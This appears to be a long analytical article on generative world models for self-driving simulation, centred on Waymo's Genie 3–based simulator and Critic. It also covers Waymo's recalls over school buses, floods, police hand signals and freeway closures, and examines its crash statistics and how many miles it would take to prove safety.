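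Genie 3 produces images but no lidar data, so Waymo trained it further to produce readings for its own lidar sensors too. Waymo hasn't explained how it did this, but the Chinese company Baidu describes a method for its own simulator in *Apollo World* (2026). Baidu stores each lidar sweep as an image, in which each row stands for a beam at a certain height and each column for a direction. Each pixel records whether any light came back, how strong it was and how far away the beam hit something. A network that generates video can also generate lidar data in this form. Where two sensors' fields of view overlap, the parts of the network that generate their readings exchange information, so that a lorry in the left camera's view also appears in the lidar data at the same place and time.

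Engineers can control Waymo's simulations in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions to send it along a different path and find out, for instance, whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can edit the scene layout to change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use written prompts to turn noon into night, add fog or create an entirely artificial scene.

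The model can also convert footage from a dashcam or phone into the readings that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers these its most realistic and factual simulations because they start from real events. But the model has to generate the views that the camera did not record, as in the OpenLongTail project, and also the lidar readings. If the conversion works well, dashcam footage of a rare event becomes much more useful to Waymo, and cars with a full set of robotaxi sensors, like the ones Uber is putting on the road, have less of an advantage.

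Long scenes are difficult because the model builds each frame on its own earlier frames, so small errors accumulate. NVIDIA measured how far OmniDreams' videos departed from real footage over 20 seconds. The error score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even after extra training meant to prevent this. Waymo has a more efficient variant for longer scenes, such as one in which a car has to get past a stopped vehicle on a freeway. It reports a "dramatic reduction in compute" but gives no figure.

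NVIDIA reports that OmniDreams can generate 68 frames a second for one camera on one GB300 processor, a little over twice real time for 30-frame video. At a driving speed of 30 mph, that processor would simulate 68 miles an hour and take about 1,700 years to simulate a billion miles. Ten thousand processors would need two months to do the same for one camera and no lidar. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, and if its simulator needs at all similar computing power, only a small share of those miles can have included generated images.

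### A wrong-way car

One of Waymo's clips shows its car evading a vehicle driving in the wrong direction. The simulation first follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar data. Waymo gives no measurements for this example.

Suppose the two cars are driving toward each other, each at 15 metres per second (34 mph), and are 120 metres apart when Waymo's car detects the danger. They will meet in four seconds. In the recording, Waymo's car waited two seconds, then moved right at 1.5 metres per second, and the cars passed safely. Engineers want to test a new version of the software that starts to move the car after one second.

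The simulator can use the recording for the first second. After that the new version steers the car right, and by the two-second mark the car is 1.5 metres from its recorded position, so the recorded images show the road from the wrong place. The world model takes the recent frames, the car's new position and the layout of the scene, and generates what the sensors would measure from there. The driving software responds to these readings by moving the car, and the model generates the next set.

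The wrong-way driver's behaviour is harder to simulate than the view. In the recording, the driver was reacting to a car that stayed in the lane for two seconds. If the car moved earlier, the driver might hold their course, swerve away, or swerve towards the same side of the road. Engineers can simulate all three responses by changing the layout. If the new version crashes only in the third case, its crash rate in such encounters equals the share of drivers who swerve the same way, and engineers can find out whether that share is 2% or 20% only by observing real drivers.

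### Knowledge from general video

Waymo says that most companies train their simulation models only on their own driving data, which limits the models to what their cars have encountered. Genie 3, by contrast, learned from an extremely large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

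General video is therefore a third source of knowledge, besides fleet recordings and hand-built simulation. Waymo's model can simulate an elephant even if no Waymo car has recorded one and no designer has built and animated a 3D one. The model still depends on footage of real elephants, but that footage doesn't have to come from a self-driving car.

Developers seem to need only a modest amount of driving data on top of this. NVIDIA started OmniDreams from Cosmos, its own general video model, and added about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. If Uber's collection fleet met its target, it would record that much in ten days at 30 mph. Baidu trained the main version of its generator on only 55,000 half-minute scenes, or about 460 hours, though it could choose them from a service that had driven more than 390 million km. Fleet size therefore doesn't appear to limit how well a developer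 can simulate what streets look like.

OmniDreams was built in much the same way as Waymo's model, but it generates only camera images, and NVIDIA has released it for others to use. The British developer Wayve instead trained its GAIA models mainly on its own driving recordings to generate camera video. Tesla's simulator and Mobileye's Genario also start from each company's own recordings.

Hand-built simulation can also help train these models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker, combines general video and real driving with crashes staged in game engines and in CARLA. Xiaomi's researchers argue that adding more ordinary video isn't enough to teach a model the consequences of rare events, because such video contains so few of them.

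Even with a simulator trained on general video, an engineer has to think of an unusual object, such as an elephant, before asking for it. The model may then fail to simulate it well. When NVIDIA's researchers pasted an unusual object into the first image, the layout had no matching box giving its position or motion, and the generated video was often distorted. They improved the results by randomly deleting the boxes of moving road users during training, so that the model learned to infer motion from the images.

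### The Critic

Waymo also has to judge how the car drove in all these scenes. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a Critic that evaluates driving both on the road and in simulation. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, and for lesser faults such as uncomfortable braking.

The Critic, the Simulator and the Driver (Waymo's name for its driving software) all come from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle burning beside a clear lane. A third predicts how other road users will move and proposes paths for the car. Waymo adapts the network into three large "teachers", one each for the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. These are too big to run in a car or to simulate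 hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "students" to imitate them.

Waymo uses the Critic in two learning loops. In the inner loop, the Driver trains in the Simulator by reinforcement learning, and the Critic evaluates its driving. The outer loop starts on real roads. If a driverless car brakes late for a cyclist, for example, the Critic flags the event, and Waymo generates better responses to use as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. The Driver must also pass a safety review before Waymo puts it on the road.

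The Critic is a practical way to find the scenes that a particular system handles badly, a problem that Mobileye's Meteor also addresses. It also makes driverless miles more useful, because it can search them for faults that no human driver corrected.

But a shared foundation could give all three models the same blind spots. If the network misreads a construction worker's hand signal, the Driver may ignore the signal and the Critic may miss the error. Waymo warns that without a good critic the Driver would be "grading its own homework", and a critic built from the same network only partly removes that risk. Waymo has other checks, including a separate safety layer in the car, expert reviewers and complaints from riders. It doesn't report how many faults the Critic misses, or how the Genie-based model relates to the Simulator described two months earlier.

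### Checking scenes that nobody recorded

Developers can test a generated version of an ordinary street by comparing it with a real recording, but they have no recordings of a tornado or an elephant from the car's sensors.

Lidar is a particular problem because general video contains none. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most generative world models work mainly with images. Baidu tested its generator on 200 ordinary scenes held out of training. The version fast enough for closed-loop use scored 0.947 out of 1 for predicting which beams would return a signal. Its points lay about a third of a metre from the real ones on a standard measure. An error of that size may matter little for detecting a lorry, but more for measuring a narrow gap.

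When Baidu's researchers changed the weather to heavy rain, the simulated lidar returns from the road became sparse. This is realistic, because standing water reflects the beams away from the sensor. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged it by looking at examples. A simulated elephant would be easier to check than a simulated flood, because a developer could scan a real elephant with lidar for comparison.

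How accurately a simulation must model water depends on the test. To test whether the car stops before a flooded road, the simulation only has to reproduce how the water appears to the car's sensors from a distance. If the car drives in, engineers also need to know how deep the water is and when the tyres lose their grip, but a model trained on video has mostly learned what floods look like. Baidu uses a separate model of the vehicle's physics to calculate how the car responds to steering and braking, but its examples don't include driving through a flood.

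People's reactions may be the hardest part to simulate. Google DeepMind listed interactions between several independent road users or characters as an unsolved problem for Genie 3, and still lists it on *Genie 4*, its page for the October 2026 successor. Waymo doesn't appear to have said whether it will switch to the newer model.

World models can also understate danger, as researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison show in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). They took 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a crash and had two research models, Vista and GEM, continue each one from half a second before impact. Vista generated the crash in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the others, the car with the camera slowed down contrary to its instructions, the other vehicle sped away or vanished, or the gap between them never closed. The researchers attribute this to training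 data in which almost every dangerous moment ends safely.

They then trained a model on ordinary driving together with about 6,200 clips of real crashes, and it generated the crash in 86% of the scenes. It also generated crashes in 8% of uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for each of the other models. In a test with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, each model generated the results of braking and of continuing, and a scoring rule chose between them. Once the dummy had started to cross, the rule always chose braking when it used the new model's results, but only 30% of the time when it used Vista's.

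This study didn't include Waymo's model, and Waymo's engineers can avoid some of these errors by specifying where other vehicles go. Still, the result is a good argument for recorded data from real crashes, because the model it tested apparently learned something from a few thousand of them that it had not learned from ordinary driving.

Baidu's simulator could have a similar bias for a different reason. A separate model, trained on recorded traffic, controls how each road user moves. Baidu penalises this model for collisions during training, and the simulator normally replaces any movement that would cause one. These measures keep the traffic sensible but may remove some of the careless drivers that a safety test needs. Engineers can turn off the replacement step or make the simulated drivers more aggressive, but then they have to decide how careless real drivers are.

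### Whether generated tests predict driving on the road

Developers often rate world models by how closely the generated videos resemble real ones, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, questions whether a better score means a better simulator. *WorldLens* (2025) proposes a test in which driving software steers through the generated video until it finishes the route, crashes or leaves the road. This is closer to how simulators are used, but a simulator in which hazards vanish could still score very well.

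Xiaomi has made the most direct comparison with real roads. Its engineers tested six versions of their driving policy in the generated simulator and in real vehicles, and ranked them by how often they changed lanes dangerously or braked late. The rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one test counted faults and the other awarded points. With only six versions, the true correlations could be much weaker, and Xiaomi gives these two faults as examples without listing others. The result suggests that a generated simulator can help a developer choose between versions, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict a crash rate.

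NVIDIA compared four driving policies on 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in a simulator that reconstructs real streets. The policies ranked in the same order in both. But three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so the order was easy to guess. The researchers counted only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works well, so the comparison didn't test whether OmniDreams is accurate further away, where developers need it most. To match the simulator's pace, the driving software could change its plan only about every half second, so a car at 30 mph could travel about 7 metres before responding to a hazard.

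There is less evidence on whether generated scenes make cars drive better. comma.ai's policy learned to change lanes much more reliably by practising in a world model, and users then drove with it on real roads. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams into a driving policy, which had collisions in 4.2% of reconstructed scenes, against 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, a model about five times its size. Most of the improvement was in rear collisions, which can happen in such tests because the car behind doesn't react properly. NVIDIA's result also shows that learning to generate driving video is good preparation for learning to drive, not that practice in generated scenes helps.

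Waymo has published much less about its own results. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and Waymo doesn't seem to have released a technical paper on the model since. Outsiders therefore can't tell how closely its generated lidar matches real readings, or whether practising in simulated scenes with elephants and tornadoes has made the cars safer on ordinary streets. For its older collision tests, Waymo did describe how it checked the simulator against a test track.

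Waymo also doesn't believe that simulation can replace the road, although the critics on Hacker News cited the company as proof that it can. The last of Waymo's ten lessons is that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". One of its reasons is that driving without a human reveals situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over", as Vista and GEM did with the crashes. Waymo benefits from this argument, since it has many driverless miles and most of its rivals have few.

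## What driverless service at scale has revealed

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Since September 2025, though, its cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and through closed freeway lanes. In November 2026 California barred them from its freeways. These failures are useful evidence about what limits development, because Waymo has plenty of recordings and one of the most advanced simulators.

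### Waymo's crash record

Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Lambert. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles in November, apparently its whole fleet. A recall is a company's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and usually fixes them with a software update, so the cars rarely have to go to a garage.

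The safety figures cover five areas:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

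Waymo's crash rate differs fairly little between cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the roughly 1,020 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, so the overall 82% reduction depends heavily on how much Waymo drives there. The reduction in Los Angeles is smaller but still large, at 65%.

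Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do more to avoid pulling into another vehicle's path than to avoid being hit from behind. That probably explains part of the variation, although the published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit.

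An independent study found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), but its rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Waymo's good result for Austin, because police-reportable crashes include minor ones without injuries and the company had presumably driven few miles there by the end of 2024.

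### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human injury-crash rate from police reports of crashes and official estimates of how far people drive in each area, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts that rate in two ways.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, while Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Dividing the police-reported crash rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the benchmark by almost half. Even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury benchmark does not include this correction.

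The other adjustment accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers split their miles equally between a quiet suburb, with one injury crash per million miles, and a busy centre, with five, so the city's average is three. A taxi service that drives 80% of its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Waymo reweights its benchmarks this way. If its cars tended to avoid the most dangerous streets within each district, the benchmark would be a little too high, making them look safer than they are.

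Chance can't explain how few serious crashes Waymo has had. About three of its crashes involved a serious injury or a death, compared with the 58 expected from human drivers. With a count that small, the long-run average could plausibly be as high as nine, but that would still be 85% fewer than 58.

The comparison is with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis make streets safer, but it is lenient for judging whether they drive as well as a careful person. The comparison also applies only to the kinds of road Waymo uses. Analysts are concerned that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

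### Recorded miles and driverless service

The total distance a company has recorded is a poor guide to how much driverless service it can run. Tesla's customers have probably driven about 60 times as far with FSD engaged as Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by June. But Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles from April to June. At that rate, it takes less than three weeks to match the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced for its robotaxis in December.

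Baidu's robotaxi service has logged 390 million km (about 240 million miles), but the figure is harder to compare with other companies' driverless totals because some of those trips may have had a safety operator in the car. Comparable driverless totals for Zoox and for Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, are hard to find.

There are too few companies, and they differ in too many other ways, to establish a correlation between how much driving a company has recorded and how far its driverless service has progressed. But Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless service, when it should be far ahead if recordings were the main thing a developer needed.

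### School buses that had stopped

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded away. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped correctly, then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why a car waiting for a school bus could drive on. Its software had long included features to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus, or some other priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

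Waymo had installed the release across most of the fleet by mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

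The software update did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the company announced the update, although Waymo believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

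In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That suggests later changes helped, though violations can go uncited.

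A shortage of recordings probably did not cause the original fault. School buses stop on ordinary streets every weekday, and the fault appeared only after the August release. Waymo could also have simulated the situation, since a stationary bus with flashing lights is much easier to specify than an elephant. But the test would have caught the fault only if the simulated traffic led the new software to make the same wrong prediction and the test ran long enough. A run of 8 to 14 seconds, the length used in public benchmarks, could easily end while the car was still waiting correctly behind the bus.

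### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, its software might slow down for such water but not stop.

The same day, Waymo tried to keep its cars away from floods by tightening its weather restrictions and changing its maps to exclude faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. This only partly worked. In May, two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists the final remedy as still under development, and it is unclear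 whether Waymo has since finished it.

The company had anticipated floods and had presented a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac two months before the 20 April incident. The car's software detected the water that day but responded to it incorrectly.

A simulation could have tested whether the car stopped in time. Judging which water is too deep is harder. A car that stops for every large puddle will block traffic in heavy rain, and neither cameras nor lidar directly measure the depth of muddy water. Engineers would need real examples with measured depths to decide where to set the limit, and recorded data of that kind may well have been scarce for this failure.

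### Emergency scenes and hand signals

Waymo wrote in 2023 that its cars met an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. At that rate, they would have met more than 2.7 million over the driverless miles counted in its safety figures, so these encounters aren't rare by ordinary standards. But the scenes around emergency vehicles vary widely, and the people in charge at those scenes can override the usual rules of the road.

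In July 2026 NHTSA warned that driverless vehicles from more than one developer had shown a pattern of interfering with police and other first responders. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that crash statistics miss this kind of problem almost entirely. Blocking an ambulance, for example, is not a crash. A Waymo vehicle blocked one for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

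One failure at a junction ended in a collision, after something briefly hid an officer whose directions a Waymo car was following. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and recalled its fleet later that month over the cars' response to hand signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the car probably treated the instruction as finished once it could no longer see the officer.

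Waymo knew before the November failure that hand signals were difficult. In August it had used an officer directing traffic at a crash as its example of why a car needs a model that can reason about a scene. Engineers could have simulated the failure by driving a virtual van between the car and the officer. But they would have had to think of that case first, and many different things can go wrong at a junction where an officer is directing traffic.

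### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. Within six months, its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of 13 of these incidents, which happened in two ways.

Six incidents involving Waymo cars happened in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. The cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company stopped freeway driving again and decided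 in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The June update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when the software suspected it was in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Driverless cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and public rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

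The cars continued to mishandle closures. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. The three cars on 9 November appear to be the ones that entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports a separate incident that week in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

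California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing or operating on the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its remedy works. A department spokesperson said the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). At the end of November, its cars were still off freeways because it had no software remedy.

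Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall, but 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 entries.

Waymo had anticipated roadworks, as it had floods. In 2023 it listed construction among its main areas of work, including cones of every colour and size and lane changes where the proper signs were missing. Cones and closed lanes are easy to place in a simulator, but it is harder to reproduce whatever else on the road led a car to take the closed lane. After May, engineers had seven recorded examples to vary in simulation, and they presumably used them. The October incidents therefore suggest that Waymo's tests, simulated or otherwise, were not good enough to show that the fix would work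 at closures the cars had not yet encountered.

### A false summit?

Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai claimed in ten lessons published in August 2026 that driverless miles have "no substitute" and that driver assistance leads to a "false summit". In the metaphor, a developer climbs for years towards what looks like full autonomy, then finds that the real peak is elsewhere.

When a supervised car starts to make a mistake, the human supervisor takes over, and nobody learns how the mistake would have ended. If supervisors take over 100 times in a million miles, the developer can't tell from that count whether the system would have crashed once or 20 times without them. A developer can simulate what would have followed each takeover, as Waymo does, but the result then depends on how the simulated people react.

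When a person takes over, as with Tesla's stuck cars, we also don't see how the car would have handled the aftermath of its mistake. A driverless car may have to recognize that it is already inside a closed lane, stop where it won't endanger the workers, and get help. Waymo's June recall included changes to remote assistance for this situation, and the company would have been unlikely to discover the need for them with people at the wheel.

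Waymo's failures are weak support for the argument, because supervised driving on the same scale would probably have exposed most of them. An alert supervisor would notice a car setting off beside a stopped school bus, slowing only a little for a flood or driving between cones. The takeover would mark the moment for engineers and greatly reduce the danger. Using paid staff to supervise more than half a million miles a day would have been very expensive, but Tesla's customers supervise their cars without pay. They may not do it reliably, since an owner who is happy to pass a stopped school bus won't brake.

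Waymo also uses supervised miles. In July 2026 it was testing its software in a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board as a step towards driverless operation. This doesn't contradict Thirumalai, who objects to "simply improving" driver assistance and expecting it to turn into a robotaxi, but it makes the two routes less different than the mountain metaphor suggests. Tesla's driverless service is also evidence that a company can make some progress towards driverless operation by starting from driver assistance, even if the service is small and sometimes needs remote drivers.

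Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt favor Waymo because of its long head start, and that faster progress in AI could still provide a quicker route. According to Lambert, Tesla's supporters similarly expect its software to work almost anywhere once it is good enough, which would let Tesla quickly overtake a company that opens one city at a time. Lambert sees no clear evidence that this is happening.

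Thirumalai's claim seems right about measuring how well a driverless car performs, but less convincing about training one. Only driverless miles directly show how often a car with no human backup crashes, gets stuck or obstructs an ambulance. But comma.ai's policies learned in a simulator to recover from errors, and Waymo's researchers reduced failures in hard scenes by training in simulation. Nothing in Waymo's recalls suggests that a car needs driverless miles to learn to wait for a school bus.

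### How many miles would prove safety

The distance needed to prove that driverless cars are safer than human drivers depends on which outcome is compared, and it is longest for deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was lower than that of human drivers.

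They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a fleet's true rate were R, and deaths happened independently, the chance of none in M miles would be

P(no deaths) = e^(−RM)

The test requires a distance at which this chance is only 5%. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would then be unlikely to get that far without a death:

e^(−RM) = 0.05

M = −ln(0.05)/R = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

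Waymo's total in June was almost exactly this distance, but that doesn't mean it had passed the test. The calculation requires no deaths at all, and Waymo's figures group deaths with serious injuries, of which it had about three. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human rate also comes from the whole country, including rural roads and freeways, so it isn't the right benchmark for taxis that work mostly on city streets.

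Passing the test would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a developer would have to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. If the cars were much safer than people, it would take longer, because deaths would be less frequent.

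Injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so Waymo has already driven enough to settle how its injury crash rate compares with that of human drivers on the streets it covers. Deaths are too rare for this, so a developer has to infer their rate from less serious crashes or estimate it with accelerated tests in simulation. Both methods depend on assumptions about how often a dangerous encounter becomes fatal.

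### When the software changes

RAND's formula assumes that the driver stays the same over all the miles, but Waymo described its software updates in 2023 as coming out "like clockwork". If it released a new version every six weeks and drove 4 million miles a week, each version would drive 24 million miles. If nobody died in that time, Waymo could say with 95% confidence only that the version's fatality rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate.

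Restarting the mile count with every software release is too strict, because a new version usually drives much like the old one. But adding up the miles from all versions overstates the evidence for the current one, as the school bus fault shows. The software used before the August 2025 release hadn't shown the fault, so its driverless miles provided no evidence of it. The fault came from a change to a general prediction method that wasn't specific to buses.

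Developers therefore rely on simulation to check that each new version is at least as good as the last. They can run the old and new software through the same scenes in a few hours, which no road test could do. This may be the most important use of simulation in a working robotaxi service. But the check evidently missed the school bus fault, and Waymo hasn't said whether the test lacked the right scene or the simulated car behaved differently from the real one.

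A driverless service changes over time, as does its software. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, its long record on city streets offered little evidence of how its cars would handle a ramp closed at night. The next change may be a new type of car or driving in snow.

The assumption that crashes are independent is also weak, because Waymo's cars share their software, while human drivers make different mistakes from one another. On 18 May seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the same region, and each of the five that passed the ramp signs in Phoenix on 19 April made the same error. A fleet can therefore drive a very long way without a death and then have several from one fault. Confidence intervals that assume independence will make such a fleet look more predictable than it is.

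### Simulated miles without a measure of coverage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, rejects the idea that simulated miles can make up the difference when road miles accumulate too slowly. Asked about American companies that cite 10 billion or more simulated miles without an accident, he told the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in October 2026 that such claims make no sense technically. He said a simulated mile has to correspond to real driving, and the company has to state the weather, roads and vehicle it simulated.

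Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody can say how many of the dangerous situations a car may meet have been covered by the simulated miles. Engineers testing conventional software use coverage criteria. For example, they can list every branch in a program, meaning each path it can take depending on a condition, and count how many the tests have exercised. There is no comparable list of driving situations, and a neural network's parameters don't divide into branches that correspond to them. Sifakis argues that without such a measure, there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

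Sifakis divides driving into about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can check each one separately, but they also have to check combinations, and the number of these grows quickly. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 possible pairs and 455 sets of three, without counting variations in the weather, the road or other road users. Waymo's failures often involved combinations of this kind. Its cars could stop for a school bus and could keep out of a bus's way, but sometimes made mistakes when both rules seemed to apply. In May, some of them avoided freeway hazards by driving into a closed lane.

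A billion simulated miles may contain every manoeuvre millions of times and still leave out the pair of manoeuvres that matters in combination. Another billion miles of the same kind would change very little. Critics make much the same complaint about recording more ordinary traffic.

Full coverage is a very demanding standard, though. Nobody has proved that a driving test covers every danger a new driver will face, and societies accept human drivers based on a short test and a long statistical record. Sifakis also advises the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao, whose robotaxi project checks safety one part at a time, starting with how passengers get in and out. He therefore has some professional interest in that approach, as Waymo has in driverless miles.

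The lack of a coverage measure doesn't undermine Waymo's crash record, because the comparison of 182 injury crashes with about 1,020 is based on what happened on real streets, including all the combinations that nobody had listed. But the record can't give the same assurance about the next software release or the next kind of road. When Waymo had to decide in June whether its cars were ready to return to freeways, it had no accepted way to measure how many kinds of lane closure its tests had left out.
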